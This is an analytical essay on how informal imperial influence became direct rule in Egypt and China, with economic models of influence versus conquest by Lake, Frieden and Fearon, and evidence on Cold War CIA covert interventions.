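Egypt was legally a province of the Ottoman Empire, but its hereditary ruler, the khedive, largely governed as he chose. Khedive Ismail borrowed heavily in Europe to build railways, canals and a modern capital. In 1875 he sold his shares in the Suez Canal to the British government for about £4 million, and in 1876 he stopped paying his debts. The University of Warwick's *The British Occupation of Egypt* treats debt as one of the main channels of European influence, and describes Egypt as colonised before any troops landed.

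After the default, a commission representing the creditors received revenues set aside for the debt. A British controller supervised Egypt's income, and a French controller supervised its spending. In 1878 Ismail also had to accept Europeans as his ministers of finance and public works.

These reforms upset the terms on which the khedive's subjects accepted his rule. An account on The Victorian Web explains that Ismail first tried to raise more from taxpayers, which angered peasants and notables alike. European officials then tried to make taxation fairer and cut spending. This alarmed the privileged classes and "united the Army, the landlords and the Ulema", or Muslim religious scholars, "against foreign control". In 1879 Ismail dismissed the European ministers and presented himself as the leader of Egyptian resistance. Britain and France pressed the Ottoman sultan to depose him, and Ismail's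 son Tawfiq replaced him.

Tawfiq owed his position to foreigners and had little support of his own. In September 1881 Colonel Ahmad Urabi led soldiers to the palace and forced him to dismiss the government and summon an assembly. The assembly then asked to vote on the part of the budget that was not committed to debt payments. In January 1882 Britain and France answered with a joint note promising to support Tawfiq, which made him look more like their instrument. The next month Urabi became war minister.

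The two powers sent warships to Alexandria in May, and a riot there in June killed about fifty Europeans and many Egyptians. On 11 July the British ships bombarded the city's forts, on the grounds that the Egyptians were arming them against the fleet. The French ships had left, and the French parliament later refused to pay for an expedition. The Past's *All Sir Garnet* recounts that the ships destroyed the coastal batteries in a few hours, but the Egyptian army retreated inland, so Britain had to invade to defeat it. A British army defeated it at Tel el-Kebir on 13 September.

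The British cabinet wanted to restore the khedive's authority in Egypt and bring the troops home. Gallagher and Robinson argue that this plan was self-defeating, because the invasion had crushed what remained of the government Britain meant to hand power to. The prime minister, William Gladstone, described the result: "We have done our Egyptian business and we are an Egyptian government."

Britain still did not annex Egypt. The khedive kept his throne, the sultan kept his legal sovereignty, and Egyptian ministers went on signing documents. But in January 1884 the foreign secretary, Lord Granville, instructed that ministers who would not follow British advice on important matters must leave office. Evelyn Baring, later Lord Cromer, directed the government from 1883 to 1907 with the title of consul-general. *Egypt's Occupation*, a study of these years, calls the arrangement a "de facto colonial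 regime" with a mandate to represent the foreign bondholders. Egypt's legal status did not change until December 1914, thirty-two years after the takeover, when Britain declared a protectorate because the Ottoman Empire had entered the First World War against Britain.

### Why Britain occupied Egypt

In *Africa and the Victorians* (1961), Robinson and Gallagher argued that Britain was reluctant to intervene in Egypt and did so because the Egyptian government could no longer keep order, which threatened the Suez Canal and the route to India.

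Hopkins, in *The Victorians and Africa*, disputes nearly every part of this account. Hopkins judges that later research doesn't support the claims that Britain was reluctant or that France led it into the affair, and places the causes in Britain itself. British interests in Egypt were large and growing, and both Liberal and Conservative governments had upheld them since the bankruptcy of 1876. Yıldızeli, in *An Analysis of the British Invasion of Egypt (1882)*, also finds that the parties agreed on protecting the canal, the bondholders and British prestige.

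The bondholder explanation may also apply to Gladstone himself. According to an essay on E-International Relations, he had 37 percent of his personal wealth in Egyptian stocks by 1882, though it is hard to tell whether this affected his policy. The holding gave him a conflict of interest, but it can't explain why most of the cabinet supported intervention, which they did for various reasons of their own.

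Historians also disagree about what Britain was intervening against. Many Western writers have described it as a mutiny of junior officers, but Juan Cole argues that it was a revolution with a broad social base, directed against an informal empire. If Cole is right, replacing one khedive with another could not have restored British influence, because the opposition reached well beyond the court and the army. The "disorder" that worried the British government would also have been partly a new political system whose leaders refused to cooperate on the old terms.

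Urabi's conduct is evidence against any simple claim that Britain occupied Egypt to protect the canal or the bondholders. His allies said they would honour the debt, and the assembly claimed only the revenue left after debt payments. He left the canal open until British forces seized it in August 1882. British ministers therefore acted mostly on what they feared an independent Egyptian government might do later. They may also have misjudged the danger. *The British Occupation of Egypt* (2009), a journal article, warns historians against looking too hard for rational explanations, because statesmen often act on poor information and rationalise afterwards.

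Part of the disagreement disappears if we separate the decision to invade from the failure to leave. Hopkins better explains the invasion, since many governments fell into disorder without Britain sending an army, and Egypt was unusual in how much British money and trade were at stake. Gallagher and Robinson better explain the long occupation, which ministers had not planned and for some years said they would end. But the interests Hopkins emphasises also gave Britain more to lose by leaving, so the two explanations overlap.

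The warning signs in Egypt were public. Creditors' agents entered the finance ministry in 1876, Europeans entered the cabinet in 1878, and foreign governments brought down the ruler in 1879. The British government's statements about its intentions were much less informative. It probably meant its promises to withdraw, but the conditions it set for withdrawal were never met.

### The Chinese treaty ports

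Britain had defeated China by 1842, and the peace treaty gave Britain Hong Kong and opened five ports to British trade. Further agreements let British subjects answer to their own consuls' courts and limited Chinese import duties to about 5 percent. A second war, from 1856 to 1860, opened more ports. Other powers signed similar treaties, most with a most-favoured-nation clause, which gave a country any privilege that China granted to another. These clauses weakened the case for seizing territory, because a power could share in its rivals' gains without governing anything.

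At the end of the 1860s Herman Merivale, the senior civil servant at the India Office, saw a new British sphere emerging between India and Japan. Attard quotes him as calling it "almost an empire, in all but in name", held by possession in some places and by treaty in others. So an official in London could recognise informal empire while it was growing. The foreign secretary, Lord Clarendon, took a narrower view of China in 1870, and told the government's critics that British interests there were "strictly commercial".

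The collaborator in this case was the imperial government in Peking, and one foreign institution strengthened it. In 1853 rebels drove the customs officials out of Shanghai. The following year, the foreign consuls and the local Chinese authorities agreed that foreign inspectors should assess the duties there. This grew into a national customs service, which Robert Hart, from Ulster, ran from 1863 until 1911. Hart worked for the Chinese government, and the service gave Peking a dependable income. Foreign influence over taxation took money from the local rulers in Bengal and Egypt, but in China it also supplied some, at least until the 1890s.

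That changed after Japan defeated China in 1895. China had to borrow abroad to pay an indemnity and pledged its customs revenue to the lenders. In 1898 Germany, Russia, France and Britain each obtained leases on Chinese harbours, and many observers expected a partition. Two years later the Boxers, a movement hostile to foreigners and Christians, besieged the foreign legations in Peking with the court's support. Eight powers sent troops and captured the capital.

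By Robinson's theory, the powers should have taken over at this point, because their collaborator, the Qing dynasty, had openly defected. Instead they left the dynasty on the throne and imposed an indemnity of 450 million taels of silver. None of them wanted to govern several hundred million people, and each feared what the others would do if it tried. Gallagher and Robinson add that Britain had benefited from its earlier restraint, because Peking turned to British diplomats for help against the powers threatening to divide China.

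Foreign control of China remained partial. Osterhammel's *Semi-Colonialism and Informal Empire in Twentieth-Century China* notes that the eighteen provinces of China proper never came under foreign domination. China mostly kept its own currencies and conducted its own foreign affairs, and other countries recognised it as sovereign. Britain and the United States gave up their separate legal jurisdiction there in 1943, a century after Britain acquired it.

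British officials did not plan to annex China and, as their refusal over Shanghai in 1862 suggests, did not want to. Japan's conduct in Manchuria shows that one power's restraint was little guarantee of another's. Japan had held a railway there since 1905 and guarded it with its own troops. In September 1931 officers of that garrison blew up a piece of the track, blamed the Chinese and began to conquer the region. The government in Tokyo had not ordered this but accepted the result. The railway guards were a visible precursor, but they had been there for twenty-five years before the conquest began.

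### How stable was influence?

The East India Company held influence over Bengal for eight years after Plassey before it took over the revenue. Britain invaded Egypt only six years after the default. Foreign privileges in the Chinese ports lasted about a hundred years. Many of the same events occurred in all three places, so most of them are poor predictors, by themselves, of whether influence will turn into rule.

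| Event | Bengal | Egypt | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreigners receive tax revenue for money owed | by 1760 | 1876 | 1860 |
| Foreigners supervise or control tax collection | 1765 | 1876 | 1854 |
| Local forces fight foreign privileges | 1756, 1763 | 1882 | 1900 |
| Foreigners remove the ruler | 1757, 1760, 1763 | 1879 | never |
| Main rival powers drop out | 1759 | 1882 | not before 1914 |
| Britain or the Company takes over | 1765 | 1882 | never |

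In China, foreigners took a share of the revenue and faced an armed revolt, but no general takeover followed. However, they never removed the ruler, and they always had rivals. Removing a ruler shows that the stronger power can do it, and the replacement tends to have less support at home, which makes another crisis more likely. In Bengal, the Company had beaten the French in 1757 and the Dutch in 1759, so no other European power could stop it. In Egypt, France withdrew just before the invasion.

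Rivalry can also hasten a takeover. Britain occupied Egypt partly because it feared France. A power that expects one particular rival to seize a territory has a reason to seize it first. If several rivals can each block the others, as they could in China, the weaker state has a better chance of survival.

*European Informal Empire in China, the Ottoman Empire, and Egypt* (2020) finds that informal control was stable in China and the Ottoman Empire but met resistance and broke down in Egypt. It attributes the difference to contestation, meaning how far rivals compete for power within the state, and to rent-seeking, meaning how far people use political power to enrich themselves. This fits Robinson's emphasis on local politics, but three cases are too few to separate these causes from foreign rivalry or the size of the country.

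The expected value of overt takeover rose in Bengal because the Company's victories made failure less likely and Clive's forecast raised the apparent value of success. In Egypt, the value of influence collapsed when the khedive could no longer deliver what Britain wanted. In both cases, officials who had no plan to rule took a series of steps to protect their existing influence, and each step weakened the people through whom they exercised it. A sincere preference for influence therefore gave the weaker party little protection, because the preference lasted only while influence was succeeding.

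These cases can show how influence turns into rule, but not how often it does. Historians know Bengal and Egypt well because they ended in conquest, and China because many people expected it to be conquered. Uneventful arrangements, like most of Britain's dealings with Argentina, attract less attention. A fairer sample might begin with every government that defaulted on foreign loans in the 1870s. That sample would include Egypt, the Ottoman Empire, Peru, Uruguay, Honduras and Costa Rica. No creditor state occupied any of the other five to collect debts.

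## Economic theories of the choice between influence and rule

Explanations of why Britain occupied Egypt, while no creditor occupied Peru, usually depend on what Britain stood to lose in Egypt, what it would have spent on governing Peru, and how far a creditor could rely on a debtor's promises. In the 1990s several political scientists used ideas from economics to compare such factors more systematically.

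### The cost of ruling and the cost of being let down

A car maker can buy headlights from whichever supplier is cheapest that week, sign a long contract with one supplier, or buy the supplier outright. No contract covers everything, and if demand for cars doubles, the supplier may use a gap in the wording to ask for more money. Owning the supplier solves that problem, but then the car maker has to run a headlight factory. According to Wikisum, Lake's 1996 theory rests on an analogy of this kind. The one-off purchase corresponds to anarchy, in which states owe each other nothing. The long contract corresponds to an alliance, and buying the supplier corresponds to an empire.

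The supplier's demand for more money is a case of opportunism. Between states, opportunism means that the weaker party uses its remaining freedom to default, defect or turn to a rival. Wikisum's examples include a partner doing less than its share, starting a war and dragging the other state in, leaving when it is needed, and insisting on new terms once the other state depends on the arrangement. The expected cost of opportunism is the chance that a partner will act opportunistically multiplied by the damage if it does. Lake argues that this cost falls as a relationship becomes more hierarchical, because the subordinate has fewer decisions left to misuse.

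Governance costs, by contrast, rise with the degree of hierarchy. A state that controls more of its partner's affairs has more to monitor. It must also pay the partner more to submit willingly or, if the partner refuses, spend more on coercion. The state chooses the degree of hierarchy that minimizes the sum of the two costs.

An invented example shows how this works. Let h be the degree of hierarchy, from 0 for an alliance to 1 for an empire. Suppose opportunism costs 100(1 − h)² and governance costs 60h², so that the total is

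C(h) = 100(1 − h)² + 60h².

An alliance costs 100 and an empire costs 60, so a state that could choose only between these two would choose empire. But some intermediate levels of hierarchy cost less than either. As h rises, the cost of opportunism falls at a rate of 200(1 − h) and the cost of governance rises at a rate of 120h. The total cost is lowest where these rates are equal, at h = 0.625. There the state has a good deal of control, though well short of annexation, at a total cost of 37.5.

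If governance costs triple, perhaps because the population has begun to resist, the second term becomes 180h² and the best choice falls to about h = 0.36. The state tolerates nearly three times as much opportunism as before (about 41 instead of 14) because preventing it has become too expensive. A government that lets its client misbehave may therefore still want control as much as before.

The squared terms make the state's choice change gradually. If the costs were linear, as in 100(1 − h) + 60h, the state would choose full empire, and if governance costs tripled it would switch to pure alliance. The theory thus allows both gradual and sudden change, depending on how the costs rise. Bengal, where the Company gained one district after another, looks more like gradual change, and Egypt in 1882 looks more like a sudden switch.

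Lake illustrated the theory with the early Cold War. According to Wikisum's summary, Western Europe depended so heavily on American money and protection that the United States had little fear of being abandoned. Ruling Western Europe would have been expensive, since the United States would have had to turn on its allies and then run an occupation from across an ocean. The Soviet Union's governance costs were lower because it already had troops throughout Eastern Europe, where it had fought Germany without its allies alongside, and because it extracted considerable resources from the region until 1956. It also had more reason to expect defection, since its partners generally feared it more than they feared the West, and many had seen Nazi Germany as a useful counterweight to it.

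The comparison fits the theory but is a weak test of it. The United States faced a low risk of opportunism and high governance costs, while the Soviet Union faced the reverse, so either difference alone could have produced the result. A state that distrusted its partner but also faced very high costs of ruling it would be a harder test, because the two factors would then favor different choices.

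Lake expected the theory to be difficult to test. Researchers have no ready measure of either cost, and the theory depends on the costs leaders expected, which may differ from the actual ones. Researchers also see only the relationship a state chose, so they cannot observe the costs of an alternative, such as an American empire in France.

### What the investors owned

*International investment and colonial control* (Frieden, 1994) looks at the property that foreigners had at stake. Investors abroad hope to earn rents, meaning income beyond what it takes to keep the business going. A local government can take some rents easily. If it seizes a copper mine, it can sell the copper to anyone, and the former owners can't move the ore. Seizing Ford's local assembly plant brings much less, because the plant earns money mainly as part of Ford, which supplies the designs and the name. Frieden remarks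 that the government could presumably sell the plant back, but few companies would risk a second seizure.

A mine that is easy to seize can also be easy to guard, since one power's soldiers can surround it. A foreign creditor's main threat, by contrast, is to refuse further credit, which works only if other lenders also refuse. Frieden calls this a "weakest link" problem, a term from the economist Jack Hirshleifer, because one willing lender can make the others' refusal ineffective. Each creditor therefore has a strong reason to cooperate with the others, and much less reason to ask its own government to annex the debtor.

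Frieden therefore concluded that direct colonial control should accompany investments whose rents one power could easily seize or protect by itself, mainly mines and plantations. Such control should be less likely where investors owned branches of multinational manufacturers, or where protecting their investments required several governments to act together.

Some of the best evidence comes from disagreements among investors of the same nationality. French bankers favoured cooperation with other powers in China, Morocco and the Ottoman Empire, according to research that Frieden cites, while French mining interests wanted a protectorate over Morocco. Both groups lobbied the same government at about the same time, so differences between countries can't explain their disagreement. Frieden also cites Stephen Kobrin's later data on governments that took over foreign firms. The most selective governments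 made 59 percent of their takeovers in mining, oil and similar industries. This supports the claim that such assets are tempting, but ease of seizure is only part of the explanation, because until 1972 governments in poorer countries nationalised oil less often than other industries, and then in three years they took over most of the foreign oil investment there.

Egypt fits the theory imperfectly. Its government's foreign debts should have led to joint control by the creditors, as happened in 1876. The Suez Canal, a fixed asset that a single navy could hold, would then explain the British occupation. But it would have been hard to tell in advance, from the theory alone, whether the debt or the canal would matter more.

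Colonial rule may also shape investment. A colonial government that grants mining concessions and does little for factories will end up with mines, even if no mine owner asked for the colony. Poor regions also tended to have mines, few factories and weak armies, so their weakness might explain both the type of investment and the conquest. Frieden acknowledges that economic development is probably correlated with the type of investment.

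Frieden's account rests on a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides would prefer to conflict fails because one side can't be trusted to keep it later. Before a foreign company digs a mine, the local government has good reason to promise to respect its ownership. Once the company has paid for the shaft, the government could gain by breaking that promise, and the company knows this before it invests. In Frieden's interpretation, colonial rule solved the problem because the local government no longer decided whether to respect the company's ownership.

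The legal scholar Jason Yackee tested that interpretation against French Africa and rejected it. According to ilreports' *Yackee* (2022), he argues that investors there neither faced a commitment problem nor thought they did. French Africa attracted notably little private investment, even in the industries where, under Frieden's theory, colonial protection should matter most. Yackee attributes the pattern to material conditions, the economic ideas of the time, and what the French government chose to do or not do. He suggests that part of the trouble may even have been too many rights, of the wrong kind and held by the wrong people.

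This is a serious objection to the claim that colonialism's purpose was to protect investors. It is a weaker objection to Frieden's narrower claim about which investments went with colonial rule, because that claim describes a pattern across many empires, and French Africa is only one part of it. A defender might also say that France was protecting investments it hoped for but never got. That defence would need evidence that France had such hopes, which is less likely to be found given Yackee's finding that people at the time saw no problem to solve.

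### Why a deal can fail

War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over. If both can foresee roughly how a war would end, they could agree on that outcome beforehand and avoid the losses. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that many explanations of war show why a government might expect to gain more than it loses by fighting, but not why it couldn't get something better by negotiating.

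Suppose a stronger power and a weaker one disagree about policies worth 100 in total. The stronger power has a 70 percent chance of winning a war, the winner would take everything, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. Fighting is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 to the stronger power, so it will accept any deal that gives it more than 60. Fighting is worth 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 to the weaker power, so it will accept any deal that gives the stronger power less than 80. Any deal that gives the stronger power between 60 and 80 is therefore better for both sides than war.

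In general, if the stronger side A wins with probability p, and the two sides' costs are c_A and c_B as shares of the prize, the bargaining range runs from

p − c_A to p + c_B.

The width of this range is the sum of the costs, whatever the balance of power. If the stronger side's chance of winning rises to 90 percent, the range moves to between 80 and 100 but stays just as wide. The stronger side gets better terms but has no more reason to fight than before.

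Fearon's bargaining model is about war between states, but a deal in which the weaker government concedes some of its policies can also represent informal influence. The earlier comparison between influence and takeover treated the value of influence as fixed. In Fearon's model, that value rises with the chance that a takeover would succeed, because a government that expects to lose a war will concede more to avoid one. A power that could easily annex its neighbour may therefore have the least need to do so.

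In Fearon's model, the winner of a war gets the prize without spending anything to govern it. If governing uses up 30 of the prize's 100 units, war is worth only 0.7 × 70 − 10 = 39 to the stronger power, and the range of settlements both sides prefer to war widens to between 39 and 80. High governance costs therefore leave more room for influence, as in Lake's theory.

The result assumes that neither side enjoys gambling on total victory or defeat, and that the two sides can divide what they are arguing about. Fearon thinks both assumptions usually hold, since governments can pay each other or link one dispute to another. This leaves open why they sometimes miss a deal that would suit them both.

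#### Private information

One reason the two sides may go to war is that each knows things the other doesn't. Suppose the stronger power believes there is a three in four chance that war would cost the weaker side 10, and a one in four chance that it would cost only 2. The weaker side would concede up to 80 in the first case, but only 72 in the second. The stronger power can demand 72 and be sure of getting it. If it demands 80 instead, it has a three in four chance of getting 80 and a one in four chance of a war worth 60 to it, for an average of 75. It therefore does better to demand 80 and accept a 25 percent risk of war, even though in either case there is a deal that both sides would prefer to war.

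The stronger power has no reason to believe a weaker side that says it is tougher than it looks, because the weaker side would gain by saying so whether or not it was true. Fearon proves a version of this. If announcements carry no penalty and the stronger side does not choose its demand at random, it will make the same demand whatever the other side announces. When Russia warned Germany in July 1914 that it would not tolerate Austrian threats against Serbia, the German foreign secretary had already told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

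Mobilising an army or staking a leader's reputation on standing firm is evidence of a government's resolve, because a government with little will to fight is less likely to do either. But both actions also make war more likely. Some information loses its military value once revealed. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. If Japan had explained its plan, the Russians might have been more willing to compromise, but they would also have been better able to defeat it.

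Mutual optimism can eliminate the range. If the stronger side in the example believes it has a 70 percent chance of winning and the weaker side believes its own chance is 60 percent, the stronger side will demand at least 60 and the weaker side will concede at most 50.

#### Promises about the future

Commitment problems can cause a war even when both sides know everything. The most important kind comes from a change in power. Suppose the prize is worth 100 a year and both sides value next year's income at 90 percent of this year's. A war now would permanently decide who gets the prize and cost each side a one-time 100, equivalent to 10 a year. The rising side has a 30 percent chance of winning this year, but that chance will be 70 percent from next year on.

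Fighting now would bring the declining side 70 a year on average, or 700 in all, which leaves 600 after subtracting the cost of 100. If it waits, the rising side will be able to demand 80 a year from next year on. Even if the rising side gives up the whole prize this year in return for peace, the declining side can expect only 100 now and 20 a year afterwards, or 280 in all, so it fights.

There was a better arrangement for both. If the rising side took 30 a year for ever, the declining side would get the equivalent of 700 and the rising side 300, compared with 200 from a war. But next year the rising side could demand 80, and no court would hold it to 30. Fearon gives the condition for this kind of war as

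δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising side's chances now and later, c_B is the other side's cost of war in years' worth of the prize, and δ is the value of next year's income relative to this year's. In the example, the left side is 0.33 and the right side 0.01. A rise from 30 to 34 percent could still end peacefully, but a rise to 35 percent could not. The model is harsh partly because it lets the rising side make every demand and keep all the savings from peace.

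On this account, the declining side fears the peace it would have to accept later more than it fears an attack. The rising side does not need bad intentions, since it might sincerely want to keep the bargain today and still find next year that it can get more. Researchers have applied the same reasoning to AI systems whose capabilities are growing quickly.

Two other situations produce a similar failure. One is a large advantage from striking first. If the stronger side would win 85 percent of the time by attacking and only 55 percent of the time by defending, it needs at least 75 to refrain from attacking, while the weaker side will not concede more than 65. The other is a dispute over something that is itself a source of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands from Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused largely because they expected him to use the islands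 to press for more, and the two countries went to war.

Tax revenue and control over officials are also sources of power, so this last problem is common in informal influence. Each concession weakens the government and leaves it less able to resist the next demand. But Fearon adds that war follows only if even the smallest possible concession would greatly change the balance of power. If the weaker side can make small enough concessions, it will prefer each one to a war, and it may gradually hand over most of its authority without fighting ever making sense.

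In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) found that large, rapid shifts in power drive all three of these situations. He also disputed the assumption, common in models of private information, that war would disappear if both sides knew enough. Britain made concessions in the 1930s while it was uncertain about Hitler's aims, but became less willing to make them as it learned more. Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote shortly before the war that he could not see "any way of accommodating him".

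Keeping the peace also costs money every year. Powell shows that a state may prefer to fight if deterring an attack forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat once. The same reasoning could apply to supporting a weak collaborator. At the discount rate above, a subsidy of 12 a year has a present value of 120, so a power might rather spend 100 on a takeover if ruling afterwards was cheap.

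### Telling the theories apart

In all of these theories, a power turns to rule when it can't rely on cheaper arrangements, and its decision depends on what the weaker party could do later. The theories differ most on what would change that decision.

| Change | Opportunism and governance costs | Type of investment | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling becomes more expensive | Looser control | No clear prediction | More room for a deal |
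| The weaker party finds another patron | Tighter control, unless the patron makes ruling too expensive | No clear prediction | Better terms for the weaker party; war if its strength is about to rise sharply |
| Investors move from loans into mines | Tighter control if opportunism would now do more damage | Colonial rule more likely | No change unless the mines affect the balance of power |
| The stronger party slowly gains strength | Tighter control, because coercion is cheaper | No clear prediction | Better terms for the stronger party |
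| The stronger party quickly gains strength | The same as for a slow gain | No clear prediction | Greater risk of war |

The clearest contrast is between the last two rows. In Lake's theory, the form of control depends on the level that costs eventually reach, so a rise in power over thirty years should have the same result as an equal rise over two. In Fearon's theory, speed matters because a gradual rise lets the weaker side adjust its concessions. A historian could test this difference by comparing pairs of countries that reached a similar balance of power at different speeds.

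Well-known cases seldom distinguish the theories so clearly. In 1763 the East India Company went to war with Mir Qasim, the nawab of Bengal, who had trained a new army and abolished the British traders' advantage. The risk of opportunism had clearly risen. Bengal's land revenue was also an asset that one power could seize and hold alone, as in Frieden's theory. And Mir Qasim could not have credibly promised never to use his army to demand more. Because all three conditions held at once, each theory explains the war, and the case gives no reason to prefer one of them.

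Lake's and Fearon's ideas partly overlap, and the same case can illustrate both. If a client promises its patron 70 but will probably deliver only 55, a patron that could get 60 from a war has no reason to accept the promise. Lake would call the missing 15 a cost of opportunism, and Fearon would call the failed deal a commitment problem.

Lake later combined most of these elements in one model. In the version in *How to Run an Empire* (Lake 2020), policy in a weaker state lies somewhere on a line between what the dominant state wants and what the local opposition wants. An allied group inside the country, which historians would call a collaborating elite, wants something in between. Without outside help, the group moves policy toward its own preference as far as its strength and its leader's competence allow. The dominant state can move policy further toward what it wants by helping the group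 suppress the opposition and by buying additional concessions from the group. It can instead fight if its chance of victory is high and the costs are low. In *Indirect Rule*, a book that develops the argument, Lake concludes that the dominant state is more likely to work through allies when it has large specific assets at risk, meaning assets that would lose much of their value elsewhere, and when the costs of supporting those allies are low.

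Lake also calls these support costs "governance costs", but in his 1996 article, high governance costs led a state to choose looser control instead of direct rule. In the later model, they are the costs of influence itself, so higher costs make the dominant state more likely to leave the country alone or use force. In a discussion of the book, the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) notes that an ally may also draw its patron into conflicts the patron doesn't want, and that the opposition is likely to blame the patron for its own losses.

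The combined model suggests that removing a ruler may be a routine part of keeping influence where rulers are easy enough to replace. Lake judges that the United States could replace leaders in the Caribbean and Central America with little difficulty between 1898 and 1932, so the model predicts that it would work through local allies there and replace their leaders often. In Bengal and Egypt, by contrast, the removal of rulers came before a takeover.

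The 2020 version also reclassifies Western Europe's relationship with the United States, which the 1996 article called an alliance, as indirect rule. It gives Konrad Adenauer, the first chancellor of West Germany, as an example of an allied leader. Lake explains that the pro-American group in these countries was large. A dominant state that works through a small group has to support an autocracy, and everyone can see the arrangement. If the group is a majority, influence is compatible with free elections and looks voluntary.

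That may be correct, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a contented ally looks the same as a successfully influenced one. A similar difficulty prolonged the argument over Argentina. Statistical studies of many interventions can compare outcomes across countries, but they also need a way to identify which governments were under influence.

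## Measured returns to influence, covert intervention and conquest

During the Cold War, the United States secretly helped many foreign leaders win or keep office. Historians have since identified these leaders from declassified CIA records. In *Commercial Imperialism?*, Berger, Easterly and colleagues (2013) used this research to test whether countries bought more American goods while the CIA was backing their leaders.

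### What CIA backing did for American exports

"Commercial Imperialism? Political Influence and Trade During the Cold War" counts a country as under American influence in each year from 1947 to 1989 in which the CIA had brought the country's leader to power or was covertly supporting that leader. In Chile, the CIA helped Eduardo Frei win the presidency in 1964 and went on supporting him, so his years in office count. The count stops for 1971 and 1972, under Salvador Allende, then resumes in 1973, when a CIA-backed coup put Augusto Pinochet in power, and runs to 1988. Angola never counts, because the rebels the CIA supported there never won control of the government. The CIA intervened successfully at least once in 51 of the 166 countries in the sample, and a typical country among those 51 spent 21 years under its influence.

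Because the CIA chose where to work, Berger and colleagues compared each country's years under influence with its own other years. In outline, their model is

ln(imports from the US ÷ GDP) = country effect + year effect + β × influence + controls.

The country effect absorbs whatever stays fixed about a country, such as its distance from the United States, and the year effect absorbs worldwide changes. The controls include income, changes of leader, democracy and Soviet interventions. The estimate of β is 0.293, which the paper reports as a 29.3 percent rise in imports from the United States. The exact conversion from logarithms gives 34 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 8 to 66 percent. Without the country effects the estimate would be 0.776, so a large part of the raw difference reflects the kind of country in which the CIA intervened.

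Countries under influence bought American goods in place of other countries' goods, without importing more overall. There is no clear sign that they sold more to the United States in return.

If CIA backing had merely made trade easier, American firms should have sold more of what they already made well. To test this, Berger and colleagues divided the American share of world exports in each industry by the American share of all world exports. A ratio below one suggests that the United States is relatively bad at making that product. American sales rose most in the industries with the lowest ratios, such as footwear, textiles and drinks. An importer choosing freely would have had little reason to switch to American suppliers of these goods.

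Governments probably bought the additional American goods. Imports from the United States rose by an estimated 10 percent or so where government spending was 7.7 percent of the economy, and by about 37 percent where it was 27.7 percent. The projected rise for a country with no government spending is zero. The rise was also larger in industries that sell heavily to governments, although the only data identifying those industries came from South Korean accounts for 2000. Tariff schedules did not change more often after an intervention, and American companies did not invest more.

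Aid and loans account for at most 16 percent of the effect. Economic and military aid rose after interventions, and loans from the American export bank probably did too, so Washington might have given these governments the money to buy American goods. But including all three in the model lowers the estimate only from 0.293 to 0.246. Imports from America's allies did not rise, as they should have if anticommunist leaders preferred to trade with the West in general. This was true whether allies were defined by votes at the United Nations, membership of NATO or the OECD, or location in Western Europe.

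This is good evidence that backing a leader changed what the leader's government bought, and the argument over Argentina lacked evidence of this kind. But the aid figures exclude the CIA's secret payments, which could have paid for some of the purchases. A leader may also have bought American goods without any pressure, to keep a patron happy. And although imports did not rise in the five years before the CIA installed a leader, the CIA chose when to intervene, so the model cannot rule out every other change that happened at the same time.

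The results also don't show that the interventions were profitable. A country that had been spending the sample average of 0.20 percent of its GDP on American goods would have spent about 0.26 percent with an intervention. That increase is in sales, and the profits from it would have been much smaller. The estimate leaves out the cost of the operations. It also leaves out failed operations, because a country whose government survived a CIA plot is counted as free of influence.

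### How often covert intervention succeeded

For *Covert Regime Change* (2018), the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke searched American archives for every attempt, successful or not, to replace a foreign government between 1947 and 1989. She found 64 covert attempts and 6 overt ones. *Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021), a set of scholars' reviews of the book, reports that 25 of the covert attempts brought an American-backed government to power. That is a success rate of 39 percent, against 66 percent for overt attempts. With only six overt cases, one different result would have changed the overt rate by 17 points.

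Success rates varied widely by target. O'Rourke finds that operations against governments already allied with the Soviet Union failed eighteen times in a row before the Afghan rebels succeeded in 1989, while those meant to stop a government becoming a threat or to keep a neighbour in line worked about half the time. Covert action did best against weak states that were already democracies and American allies. Downes and O'Rourke report in *The Regime Change Temptation in Venezuela* (2025) that support for armed dissidents toppled the target in only about 10 percent of cases, and that coups succeeded more often.

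These failures reduce the expected return. If 39 percent of attempts succeed and each success raises American sales by 29 percent, the average attempt raises them by about 11 percent, before subtracting any trade lost after failures. This figure is rough because many of the leaders in the trade study were already in office when the CIA began to help them.

O'Rourke argues that covert action is popular because it is moderately less likely to succeed than overt action but costs far less. Suppose a friendly government is worth 100 to the intervener. A covert attempt that costs 5 and has a 39% chance of success has an expected value of 34, while an invasion that costs 50 and has a 66% chance of success has an expected value of 16. The covert attempt is then the better choice, and it may be even more attractive to a government that can deny its part in a failure.

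Ryan Grauer, one of the reviewers in Rovner and colleagues, doubts that American officials reasoned this carefully. They began fifteen operations against Soviet-aligned governments in 1949 and 1950, and thirteen had failed by 1956. They started three more between 1958 and 1961, again relying on dissidents, and those failed too. A government that survived an attempt was also considerably more likely to have a military confrontation with the United States over the next decade. The officials' persistence is hard to reconcile with models, like Lake's and Fearon's, in which a state compares expected costs.

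### Whether installed leaders stayed cooperative

Leaders installed by a foreign power are pulled between that power and their own people, the same conflict Robinson saw in collaborating rulers. Alexander Downes calls this conflict the problem of competing principals in a 2021 book on two centuries of regime change. Responsible Statecraft's *No way around it, all regime change policies are bound to crash* (2021) reviews the book.

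Guatemala shows how dangerous covert intervention can be. The CIA's 1954 coup installed Carlos Castillo Armas, who was assassinated three years later. His successor, Miguel Ydígoras Fuentes, let the United States train Cuban exiles in Guatemala for an invasion of Cuba. That angered some army officers, and the revolt that followed grew into a civil war that lasted more than thirty years.

Downes and O'Rourke find that rivals later removed nearly half of all externally imposed leaders by force, a higher rate than for other leaders. Their earlier research found that regime change rarely reduced conflict between the intervening state and its target or improved their relations, according to Benjamin Denison's 2020 paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Hamid Karzai, who became Afghanistan's leader with American help after the 2001 invasion, eventually sent the American government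 "my anger, my extreme anger".

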